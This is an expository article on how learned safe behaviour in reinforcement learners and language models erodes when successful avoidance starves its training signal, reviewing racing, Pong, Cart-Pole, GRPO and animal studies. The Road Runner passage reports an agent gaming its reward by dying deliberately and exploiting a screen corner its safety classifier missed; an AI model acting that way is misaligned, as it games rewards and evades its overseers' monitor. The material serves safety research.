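# How Successful Avoidance Can Weaken a Learned Safe Behaviour

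## What does it mean for avoidance to starve its own training signal?

A machine-learning system learns to avoid a danger from examples in which safe and unsafe behaviour lead to different results, such as a crash that loses points or a harmful request paired with a refusal as the right answer. Once the system has learned to avoid the danger well, it stops encountering it and those examples stop arriving. If training continues on whatever the system then produces, the new data may contain nothing that reinforces the safe behaviour. *Starvation* is the loss of the training signal behind a safe behaviour, whatever the cause.

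Researchers at Sony AI saw a clear case of this when they trained a neural network to drive a Porsche 911 alone around a track in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a PlayStation racing simulator, with rewards for fast laps and penalties for leaving the course. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) reports that as the driver improved, off-course moments became very rare among the roughly 1,200 steps of each lap. The car would then stay on the track for several epochs (blocks of training) before the driver would "forget" the penalty and start cutting corners, and the cycle repeated. Late in training, about a quarter of the versions they tested still left the track during a three-lap run.

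### How training changes a policy

A *policy* is the rule by which a learner chooses what to do. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues define it in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) as a function that maps each state to a probability for each available action. For the racing driver, a state includes the car's speed, its steering angle and the shape of the road ahead. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text.

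In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose outputs all depend on one large set of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. A labelled example changes them directly: someone supplies the right answer, and training shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes that answer more probable. A reward is only a score, so the learner has to work out which actions earned it. One common method, Q-learning, trains the network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, write the update as

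$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\big(y_t - Q(s_t,a_t;\theta_t)\big)\,\nabla Q(s_t,a_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The target $y_t$ is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, so the bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. The last factor measures how strongly each weight affects that estimate. A crash produces a low target, so the update lowers the estimate for the action that caused it.

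The trouble is that the weights behind the estimate on an empty straight also feed the estimate at the edge of a bend. To a first approximation, an update made in state $s$ changes the estimate in some other state $s'$ by

$$\Delta Q(s') \approx \alpha \cdot \text{error} \cdot \nabla Q(s)\cdot\nabla Q(s')$$

Practice on the straight changes what the network computes for the bend, even if the car never goes near it, unless the two gradients are at right angles. These side effects are large. Schaul and colleagues measured agents playing Atari games and found that a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states. They had asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates that much change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, but scores had levelled off, so most of those changes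 must have been harmless or short-lived.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, which *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the loss of previously acquired knowledge after a model learns new information. The usual experiment trains an agent on one task, such as a game, then on another, and then tests it on the first again. The racing driver had only one task, but forgetting can happen within a single task too. *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent may learn several sub-skills in sequence within one task, so the states it trains on shift as it learns. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, add that a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. A driver that has lost its estimate of how bad it is to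 hit gravel will lap exactly as before until it drifts wide.

The source of the training examples also matters. *On-policy data* come from the learner's current policy. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that other policies collected, including earlier versions of the learner's own policy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the *replay buffer* that stores these data. Each entry records a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. According to Kompella and colleagues, a buffer often holds tens or hundreds of millions of entries, and the learner trains on small batches sampled from it.

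An ordinary replay buffer delays starvation but doesn't prevent it. New entries push out old ones, and Lipton and colleagues observe that once the catastrophes have left the buffer, the updated network no longer discourages a return to them. Keeping every entry doesn't solve the problem either, because the old catastrophes become a vanishingly small fraction of the data sampled for training.

### The loop and the conditions it needs

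Put together, these pieces make a loop:

1. Danger teaches caution.
2. Caution removes danger from the training data.
3. Training on everything else keeps moving the shared weights.
4. The cautious behaviour weakens, often with no outward sign.
5. The danger returns, and brings back the examples that teach caution.

The last step makes the loop self-repairing, but every cycle requires an accident. Lipton and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to relearn to avoid them.

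Four conditions have to hold for this to happen. One is that learning continues, because frozen weights can't forget. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone in the Atari game Pong and counted how often a trained agent tried to enter it. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode with learning switched on and 0.003 with the learning rate set to zero. When it kept learning but always chose its top-rated action, the figure rose to 0.079, so random choices were not the main cause. With both learning and randomness switched off, it made no attempts. However, a frozen policy can't adapt when the world changes.

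The data also have to depend on behaviour. If engineers train a driver on a fixed archive of human driving that includes crashes, the share of crashes in the data stays the same however carefully the driver now drives. When data do depend on behaviour, examples of mistakes become rarer as an agent improves, but they return if it gets worse. Schaul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a copy of a high-performing agent kept training on data from a frozen snapshot of itself. Its play became unstable and could collapse, and they think this was partly because the copy never got corrective data from its own mistakes. The system that learns can also be different from the one whose behaviour changes. A monitor, meaning a classifier or person that watches a system and blocks or reports danger, runs short of positive examples when that system starts to behave safely.

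Forgetting also depends on states sharing weights. Lipton and colleagues note that a learner with a separate table entry for every state never forgets what it learned about its environment. A table is impractical for a continuous road, but some network designs copy this property. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that prevent forgetting entirely by freezing the weights used for past tasks and enlarging the network for new ones. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian inference, an idealised learner that updates its beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, also adapts without forgetting. New data therefore needn't erase old lessons, and does so because of how ordinary networks absorb it.

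Once crashes stop, so do the updates they caused, and caution weakens only if other updates change it. Those updates may cause aimless drift, as in the Atari measurements, or the reward may favour riskier behaviour. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the second case with a toy game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns a reward equal to its height at every turn but falls off if it climbs past the top edge. A deep Q-learning agent quickly learns to keep back from the edge. With more training, it ends up always moving uphill, because it has learned from every safe step that higher is better. The racing driver probably had a similar incentive, since cutting a corner saves time. Without such an incentive, and with only slight drift, caution might last a very long time after the crashes stop.

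### Three kinds of starvation

In the racing case, dangerous examples were nearly absent. Saunders and colleagues measured a similar decline in their Pong experiment, where one observation in 166 was catastrophic early on, but only about one in 100,000 was after the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

The signal can also vanish while training still includes dangerous cases, if every response to them earns the same reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models by reward, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Suppose a harmful request draws eight refusals, each with the full reward of 1. None is better than average, so the rewards provide no training signal. That leaves only the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version.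 *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this example to explain why a GRPO run on 30 prompts showed no learning, but it does not report how many groups had uniform rewards.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, when each answer is safe with probability $p$:

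$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model gives eight answers to a prompt and is safe 90% of the time, the group contains both safe and harmful answers on 57% of attempts. This drops to about 8% when the model is 99% safe, and to under 1% at 99.9%. The same effect can limit a decline in safety, because a model that slips back to 90% starts getting a training signal again, provided the harmful prompts are still in the training set. But if the model declines until all eight answers are harmful and score equally, they provide as little signal as eight refusals. Chen and colleagues consider this the more serious problem.

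A third possibility is that the danger cases are present, and differ in outcome, but the penalty for them has shrunk. Many safe-training methods maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times a measure of dangerous behaviour. They raise $\lambda$ while that measure exceeds a set limit and lower it while the measure stays below, so a period of safe behaviour reduces the penalty for danger. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a simulated robot task in which dangerous behaviour and the penalty oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such oscillation to the penalty lagging behind the policy's actual safety, which makes it first too weak and then too strong. The policy need not have forgotten anything,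 as it may be responding to a smaller penalty. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, even a batch full of crashes teaches the policy nothing about safety.

All three differ from a case that has much the same effect inside the network. Suppose a company takes a chat model that refuses harmful requests and trains it further on harmless customer-service conversations. Refusals may weaken because the shared weights keep changing and nothing in the data supports refusing. This is starvation without the loop, since the harmful requests are missing because a person chose a file without them, not because the model's refusals removed them. Because the file is fixed, harmful requests won't return to the data when refusals start to fail, so the accidental repair in step five never happens. However, the person who chose the file can add some refusals to it without waiting for the model to misbehave.

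### What would count as evidence

A late crash proves little by itself, because the agent may never have mastered that bend, may have been exploring at random, or may have found that taking the risk increases its reward. To show the full loop, an experimenter would have to follow one learner through four steps: it masters the danger, danger therefore becomes rarer in its data, its caution weakens while the examples are scarce, and the danger comes back. The experimenter would also have to test the weakening directly by deliberately placing the learner in dangerous states, because ordinary performance can hide it. If putting danger cases back into the data prevents the relapse, and freezing the weights also prevents it, few rival explanations remain plausible.

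Kompella and colleagues ran the data half of that test. They reserved 1% of the buffer, and 1% of each training sample, for data from the seconds around each excursion off the track. The share of policies that left the course fell from 25.3% to 11.1%, and the worst run with the reserve (18.0%) did better than the best run without it (21.0%). Average best lap times differed by only about 0.15 seconds. I think this shows that scarcity is a cause of the relapses and doesn't just occur alongside them.

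The remaining 11.1% may mean that the 1% reserve was too small, or that something else also makes the car leave the track. The weakening in step four remains an inference, because the tests recorded where the car went, not what the network estimated for leaving the course.

Other results support individual links in the loop. The Pong experiment shows that continued learning matters, but it did not test whether restoring the missing data would stop the attempts. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* found forgetting in three types of agent, and found that reusing old data slowed it, but the forgetting came after the experimenters changed the tasks, not after the agents removed the old data by behaving well. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, studied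 a case closer to the loop, a simulated vehicle that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. They suspected forgetting and began some episodes from the starting points of earlier crashes. The vehicle then drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. They reported reward but not crash rates before and after the change, so the result does little to show whether forgetting caused the crashes.

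## Do reinforcement learning agents forget dangers they have learned to avoid?

Lipton and colleagues made the first clear case that reinforcement learning agents forget dangers they have learned to avoid, in a paper released in 2016 and revised in 2018. They called a state an avoidable catastrophe if a good policy would rarely or never enter it, and they worried that a successful policy soon stops producing data about such states. Robotics researchers had a related worry. In *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016) proposed a replay buffer whose contents fall between what the current policy experiences and an even spread over all situations.

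### The hill and the pole

Adventure Seeker, the hill game that Lipton and colleagues designed, is about as simple as a learning problem can be. The player's position $s$ runs from 0 at the bottom of the hill to 1 at the top, and each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At every turn the position changes to

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta_t$$

where $a_t$ is +1 for a step up and −1 for a step down, and $\eta_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the step itself. The reward for the turn is $s_t$. The episode ends if the position goes above 1 or below 0.

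The best policy is to climb to a safe height and hover there. A player that starts at 0.5 and always climbs earns about 37 points before it falls off, around turn 50. A player that stops at 0.9 has nearly the same total by then and keeps earning about 0.9 points a turn until the game ends. The dangerous part of the hill is very small. A step up from 0.97 goes over the edge about 2% of the time, and from 0.95 the chance is roughly 3 in 100,000. A player that hovers at 0.9 therefore collects almost no data about the edge, and no episode starts near it.

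The agent that first stayed away from the edge and later always climbed was a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer.

Lipton and colleagues tested a deep Q-network (DQN) on Cart-Pole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a hinged pole. The agent receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and it earns 1 point for every step that the pole stays up. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of failures per turn. This could be because it kept forgetting what it had learned or because it never fully learned the task.

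### Forgetting or bad estimates?

Lipton and colleagues write that the agent on the hill collapsed "owing to the shape of the reward function". That allows an explanation in which the agent forgets nothing. Almost every example in the buffer comes from a safe position, where higher is better. Neural networks fit smooth trends more easily than sudden breaks, so the network may extend the upward trend past the edge, where the estimate should drop sharply. On this view, the early caution was a mistake that happened to keep the agent safe. Falls made up a larger share of the early data, so the network may have set its estimates too low across the whole upper slope, and later training overcorrected.

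The two explanations overlap, because a shortage of recent falls allows the network to extend the trend past the edge. They differ on whether the network lost an accurate estimate of the edge or never had one. Tracking that estimate through training would do much to settle the question, but Lipton and colleagues plotted only catastrophes and reward per episode.

One of their side experiments is evidence against the simplest explanation of forgetting, that the agent just lacks examples of catastrophes. They trained a DQN on catastrophic states more often than ordinary sampling would, and it did no better than the standard one. In Cart-Pole, this may be because it is already too late to save the pole five moves before it falls, so examples of the final moment can't show the agent where it went wrong. The racing driver that did benefit from reserved examples trained on the seconds around each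 excursion. But this explanation is much weaker for the hill game, where a player can escape with only a few turns' notice. In both games, adding a second network that predicted catastrophes and lowered the value estimates near them did work.

Cart-Pole helps with one part of the dispute because its reward is the same at every step, so a sloping reward can't explain a relapse. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) trained agents on it for 100,000 episodes with no replay buffer, so each update used only the latest step. Ordinary networks never kept a consistently good policy at any of the learning rates tested. The researchers suspect that a successful agent trains for so long on nearly upright poles that it overwrites its estimates for tilted ones. In their explanation, a single bad update then tips the pole to an angle the agent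 has not encountered for a while, and the agent can no longer recover.

They tested this by giving the network a longer memory. They linked each weight, $h_1$, to a chain of hidden variables $h_2, h_3, \dots$, each of which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_k}{dt} = \frac{w_k\,(h_{k-1}-h_k) - w_{k+1}\,(h_k-h_{k+1})}{B_k}$$

The chain behaves like a row of beakers joined by tubes, where $h_k$ is the water level in beaker $k$, $B_k$ is the area of its base and $w_k$ is the width of the tube connecting it to the previous beaker. Training adds or removes water only in the first beaker. Each later beaker has twice the base area of the one before, and the tubes get narrower, so the water levels at the far end change slowly and pull the weight back towards its older values. With the chain in place, and still no buffer, the agents learned Cart-Pole perfectly in most cases. Slower learning alone doesn't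 explain this, because ordinary networks had failed at learning rates from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-6}$. However, each result comes from only three runs.

In another game, Catcher, fruit drops from random places, so even a skilled player keeps visiting most of the screen. Ordinary networks learned a good policy in this game and kept it. We would expect this if forgetting caused the failures in Cart-Pole, although the two games differ in many other ways. More exploration didn't solve the problem in Cart-Pole and could make learning less stable. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that the extra random moves may only have brought the agent to unfamiliar states sooner.

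Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found similar interference on a larger scale in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Learning one segment of a game often increased the network's prediction errors in other segments, and scores levelled off because training on later segments damaged the policy the agent needed to reach them. This supports the mechanism, but the skills involved were for making progress in the game rather than avoiding danger.

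However, Cart-Pole policies also collapse when no data have been lost. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fitted the Q-function to one fixed dataset of 20,000 steps. The data came from a controller that pushed at random and soon dropped the pole, so they contained many falls. In one run, the policy from iteration 18 balanced the pole from every starting state, but the policy from iteration 19 failed badly.

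Wissmann and colleagues then removed the possible sources of error one at a time. In the last version, they replaced the network's estimates of future reward with true values from the simulator's equations, but only 28% of iterations gave a successful policy. When they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights on identical targets, the resulting policies varied widely in quality. They attribute this to sharp jumps in the true values between almost identical pole angles. A network averages over the jumps, and a small error can then reverse the choice between left and right.

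In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) describe the same problem on a physical machine. A cart on a track with hard stops at each end had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They kept every step the agent used for learning and trained on all of them. All five runs reached good policies within 120 episodes but got worse after about 200. Most of the later policies let the pole lean too far or fall, or let the cart wander from the centre.

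This experiment does involve avoidance, since the cart hit the stops only about six to twelve times in a run, out of as many as 200,000 recorded steps. But random exploratory moves kept knocking the pole down throughout training, so a lack of falls can't easily explain why later policies dropped it. Lange and colleagues also trained three new networks on a fixed dataset from the first 134 episodes, with a tenth of the original learning rate, and two of them also deteriorated. They compare the effect to overfitting but don't identify its cause.

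A few of the worst episodes ended with the cart at a stop, or with the pole never swung up, mostly when the cart had started close to a stop. In repeat tests from random positions, the policies from these episodes did about as well as the ones before and after them. Lange and colleagues therefore blame unlucky starts, but accept that the policies were not fully reliable near the stops. One would expect this weakness if the agent had almost no recent data from there, though it may never have learned that part of the track well. The researchers also found a hint that an agent's own mistakes are valuable data. A network that learned only from a replay of the recorded episodes needed 104 steps on average to steady the pole, which fell to 75 after more training on the machine itself.

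Inflated value estimates can also cause a relapse. Q-learning computes its targets from the highest estimate for the next state, so it tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that a DQN's value estimates rose in two Atari games while its scores fell. A modified method produced more accurate estimates and better policies.

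Researchers often call all of these drops "catastrophic forgetting", which makes older reports hard to use as evidence. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) uses the term for agents in the Atari game Breakout whose average score can fall from over 400 to around 200, but it lists unstable estimates among the reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) describes a DQN whose performance dropped at about 4 million steps, and attributes this to the loss of old failures from a 1 million-entry buffer. This is the starvation account, but it is an interpretation after the fact, and the buffer had already been discarding its oldest entries for about 3 million steps before the drop.

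A relapse in Cart-Pole therefore has at least two possible causes, either of which is enough on its own. Kaplanis and colleagues have good evidence that agents trained without a buffer forget. It is still unclear whether agents with a large buffer, including the DQN that started the discussion, also forget.

### Switching learning off

Saunders and colleagues came closer to isolating forgetting with their forbidden strip in Pong. For about four hours, a person watched the agent and blocked each attempt to enter the strip, which triggered a penalty. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over. The penalty was larger than the best total score the agent could earn in an episode, so the agent could never gain by entering the strip. The agent used A3C, which adjusts action probabilities directly and trains on short stretches of fresh experience, here 20 steps at a time. A3C has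 no replay buffer and doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so the objections from Cart-Pole apply less directly.

A second agent was penalized but not blocked, and it never completely stopped entering the strip. To find out why, the researchers went back to the blocked agent and counted its attempts to enter under four conditions. The table gives attempts per episode with standard errors.

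| How the agent chose its actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0 ± 0 |

The upper left figure, for ordinary training, comes to about one attempt every 80 episodes. Random choice can't be the main cause of these attempts, because when learning was on, they became more than six times as frequent once the agent stopped choosing at random.

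Saunders and colleagues also found that after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3. At 0.3, the agent would attempt such an action almost at once. Its policy was still changing long after it seemed to have learned to avoid these actions.

They do not explain the high figure of 0.079. One possibility is that an agent without randomness chose the fatal action whenever it became the most probable one, while an agent that sampled its actions often chose something else.

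Stopping learning is an informative test because it leaves the game, the network, the penalty and the blocking unchanged. It also distinguishes forgetting from poor learning, because an agent that had never learned to avoid the strip would keep trying to enter it with its weights frozen, and this one almost never did. The evidence is stronger in the lower row of the table, where the difference is more than four standard errors, than in the upper row, where it is only a little over two.

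But a learning rate of zero stops every kind of change, so this result doesn't show which change matters. Starvation is one candidate, and it fits the steep fall in dangerous observations as the agent improved. The training method may also have contributed. It included a small bonus for keeping the agent's action probabilities spread out, which tends to raise the probability of neglected actions, and penalties lower that probability again only when the agent attempts those actions. Ordinary noise in the updates could also raise it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it had no run that restored the missing attempts to the training data.

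The result also depends on when the experimenter freezes the weights. The probability that a freeze would have permanently preserved a dangerous policy sometimes reached 0.3.

In another of their games, Road Runner, the agent relapsed late for a different reason. They counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. Deaths were rare at first, then rose after 16 million frames almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. It had also found a corner of the screen where an early version of the classifier failed to recognise the danger. Nothing suggests that the agent had forgotten the danger, since dying earned it more points. Checking the reward can help to tell the two cases apart. If reward rises along with the accidents, the agent is probably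 exploiting something, and if it falls, lost skill is more likely.

### When the task changes instead

In Pong and on the real cart, the agent's own success made failures rare. Most other recent tests of forgotten safety rules change the task instead. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks of this kind. Two use simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which earn reward for distance but must stay below a speed limit (about 3.2 and 2.6 metres per second). Every million steps, the robot loses its front or back limbs, or regains them. In the third, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the safety violation at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees,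 up to 90 if it is lying flat.

They compared several methods, including PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the safety cost, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which looks for updates that increase reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. When the arm moved from the faucet to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Violations rose sharply again when the button task returned later in the sequence.

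Their own method, Safe EWC, showed no such jump. It builds on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for an earlier task. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's choices there. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Safe EWC also changes the reward, by subtracting five times the safety cost at every step.

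The table shows averages over five runs. Cost means steps above the speed limit for the robots and accumulated tilt for the arm.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
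| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

On the arm, where the jump appeared, Safe EWC succeeded at 14% of its attempts and CPO at 85%. An arm that rarely completes its task may rarely go near the mug. Another safe method had an even lower cost, 18,057, and succeeded at 1% of its attempts. The absence of a jump under Safe EWC may therefore be due more to inactivity than to memory. The costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, with a standard deviation of about 92,000 for CPO.

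The Ant results are more convincing. Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost there and earned almost the same reward. On HalfCheetah it earned slightly more reward than CPO, and its cost was lower, but the difference in cost was well within the variation between runs. On each robot, it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO, which ignored the limit.

The large reductions in cost came only with the change to the reward. Protecting the weights by adding EWC to PPO, without changing the reward, lowered the cost a little on HalfCheetah and raised it in the other two benchmarks (second row of the table). Coursey and colleagues also tried giving more protection to weights that mattered during low-cost moments, but the violations stayed close to those of PPO with ordinary EWC.

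Even so, this does not fairly test whether weight protection can preserve a safety rule. PPO had never learned the speed limit, so EWC had no safe behaviour to protect and may well have preserved the habit of speeding. The missing comparison is between Safe EWC and PPO with the safety cost in its reward but without EWC. If that PPO agent's violations jumped at a task change and Safe EWC's did not, the difference would be due to weight protection.

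The jump in CPO's violations is also weak evidence that avoidance removes its own training signal. The mug stood on the table in all three tasks and tipping it always counted as a violation, so the danger remained throughout. When the arm first switched to the button, it had not practised reaching it without hitting the mug, so inexperience could explain the violations. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had already practised the task. But the other constrained methods did not lose the rule as drastically, which suggests that the problem lies partly in CPO.

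An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes close to a null result. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) trained CPO on the two running robots with the same kinds of damage. When a HalfCheetah task returned, CPO's reward was lower than at the end of its previous visit to that task, by an average of 47% with the robot intact and 68% with the back leg missing. CPO had forgotten much of how to run, but its violations of the speed limit stayed low throughout, so it apparently had not forgotten the limit.

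This doesn't show that safety rules are harder to forget than skills, because a robot that has forgotten how to run can't break a speed limit. The same problem affects the best figure for Safe EWC in that study. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC had an average cost of 17, against 630 for CPO, and Coursey and colleagues attribute this to slower movement. The mug is a harder test than the speed limit because an arm needs skill to reach past it safely, and CPO's violations jumped on that test.

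## Why do some learners stay cautious without meeting the danger again?

Some learners go on avoiding a danger long after their last encounter with it. If the racing driver and the Cart-Pole agents forgot, it was because later updates changed the weights that their skill depended on. A learner can stay cautious without new examples if later updates can't change what it knows about the danger. But a learner that never meets the danger again also can't discover that it was wrong, or that the danger has gone.

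### Tables, frozen networks and forbidden actions

The simplest case is Q-learning with a table, where each update changes only the entry for the state and action the learner has just tried. In a network, an update at one state can change the values at others through the product $\nabla Q(s)\cdot\nabla Q(s')$, but in a table this product is zero for any two different states. Suppose this learner plays the hill game, with the slope divided into 100 cells, and gives a low value to stepping up from the top cell. That value will stay the same even if the learner then spends a million turns halfway up the hill.

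A frozen network, like the Pong agent with its learning switched off, receives no updates, so it keeps what it learned, including its mistakes. Its action probabilities change only when its input changes.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, let the network keep learning but put the memory of danger somewhere else. Each time an agent took a catastrophic action, they added that pair of state and action to a list of forbidden moves. The list acts as a *shield*, a filter between the policy and the world. If $\mathcal{S}(s,a)$ is 0 for pairs on the list and 1 for all others, the agent chooses its actions with probabilities

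$$\pi^{\mathcal{S}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a')}$$

The agent never takes a forbidden action, however strongly the network $\pi$ comes to favour it. Because the agent can't repeat the action, it receives no further penalties for it, and the network itself may never learn to avoid it. If an engineer later removed the list of forbidden actions, the agent might have no learned caution to stop it from repeating them.

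The method was tested in LavaGrid, a small maze in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. In the others, the agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the lava's arrangement, so what it learns about one arrangement doesn't help it with another. The agent with the list never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes.

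The list guarantees that result by design, so the scores are more informative. Only the agent with the list quickly reached the best policy. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes in total, but only because they almost never moved. Ordinary PPO also mostly ended up standing still, and Shperberg and colleagues suspect this was because it had lost 1,000 points too many times. A more exact memory of danger therefore allowed the agent to be bolder everywhere else. When ten agents shared one list, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

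The method needs distinct states that can recur, a list short enough to store, and a reliable way to tell which action caused the disaster. A real car is never in exactly the same state twice, and the decisive error may come well before the crash. Shperberg and colleagues suggest saving memory by deleting the entries that agents encounter least often, because better policies will no longer make those early mistakes. This could bring starvation back, because an agent that avoids a danger rarely encounters its entry, and the rule might then delete the warning.

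They also consider a shield made from a trained network, which could handle continuous states and recognise new dangers. They warn that this shield could let agents repeat old mistakes. They propose combining it with a list, but they tested only the list.

### The avoidance puzzle in animals

Psychologists began debating in the 1940s why avoidance continues when the danger no longer appears. In the two-factor theory of the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, an animal first learns to fear a signal that comes before a shock. It then learns whatever action ends the signal, because the drop in fear is rewarding. This explains how avoidance begins, but not why it lasts. An animal that always escapes in time repeatedly meets the signal without a shock, which normally makes fear fade. Once the fear has gone, the action brings no relief, and the animal should stop performing it. *Is Avoiding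 an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* explains that standard theories of reinforcement have the same difficulty, because successful avoidance prevents the outcome that taught the animal to avoid.

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the best-known counterexample in 1953. They put each dog in a box divided in two by a barrier. On each trial, the lights went out on the dog's side and a gate above the barrier rose. Ten seconds later, an intense shock came through the floor unless the dog had jumped across. Once the dogs had learned to jump in time, the experimenters switched the shock off for good, but the dogs were still jumping 200 trials later.

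*Avoidance learning*, a review of the theories, presents the dogs' continued jumping as evidence that avoidance doesn't need fear, since so many harmless signals should have removed the fear. Solomon and Wynne offered a different explanation in 1954, which they called *anxiety conservation*. A practised dog jumps within a few seconds, before its fear has time to build up, so the fear has no chance to fade. When the dog is occasionally slow, the fear returns and the relief of jumping strengthens the habit again. This explanation implies that dogs would learn more if they couldn't jump, and blocking the jump with a glass barrier did end the habit in some of them.

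However, there is evidence that fear fades while avoidance continues. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* cites Solomon's own observation that the dogs "learn to relax" when the signal appears. It also describes a later experiment in which Kamin and colleagues measured fear separately from avoidance, by testing how much the warning signal reduced rats' work for food. After 27 avoidance trials, the signal had lost some of this effect.

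Reinforcement learning offers a way for avoidance to outlast fear. In an actor–critic model, which *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes, a critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state and an actor learns which action to choose. In the standard version, both learn from the same error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts future value. Suppose the critic assigns −10 to the warning signal and 0 to the safe compartment. A jump that avoids the shock gives an error of +10, which makes the actor more likely to jump and raises the value of the signal. After many jumps, the signal's value and the error are both close to 0. An error this small barely changes the actor, so it remains just as likely to jump even though the critic no longer rates the signal as bad.

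Real avoidance can still wear off. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rodents saw a light about ten seconds before a shock they could not at first escape. The experimenters then turned off the shocks and, at the same time, let the animals jump a barrier. Over the next 20 trials, the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although there were no more shocks to avoid. They kept jumping for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying put beyond the point when the shock used to come.

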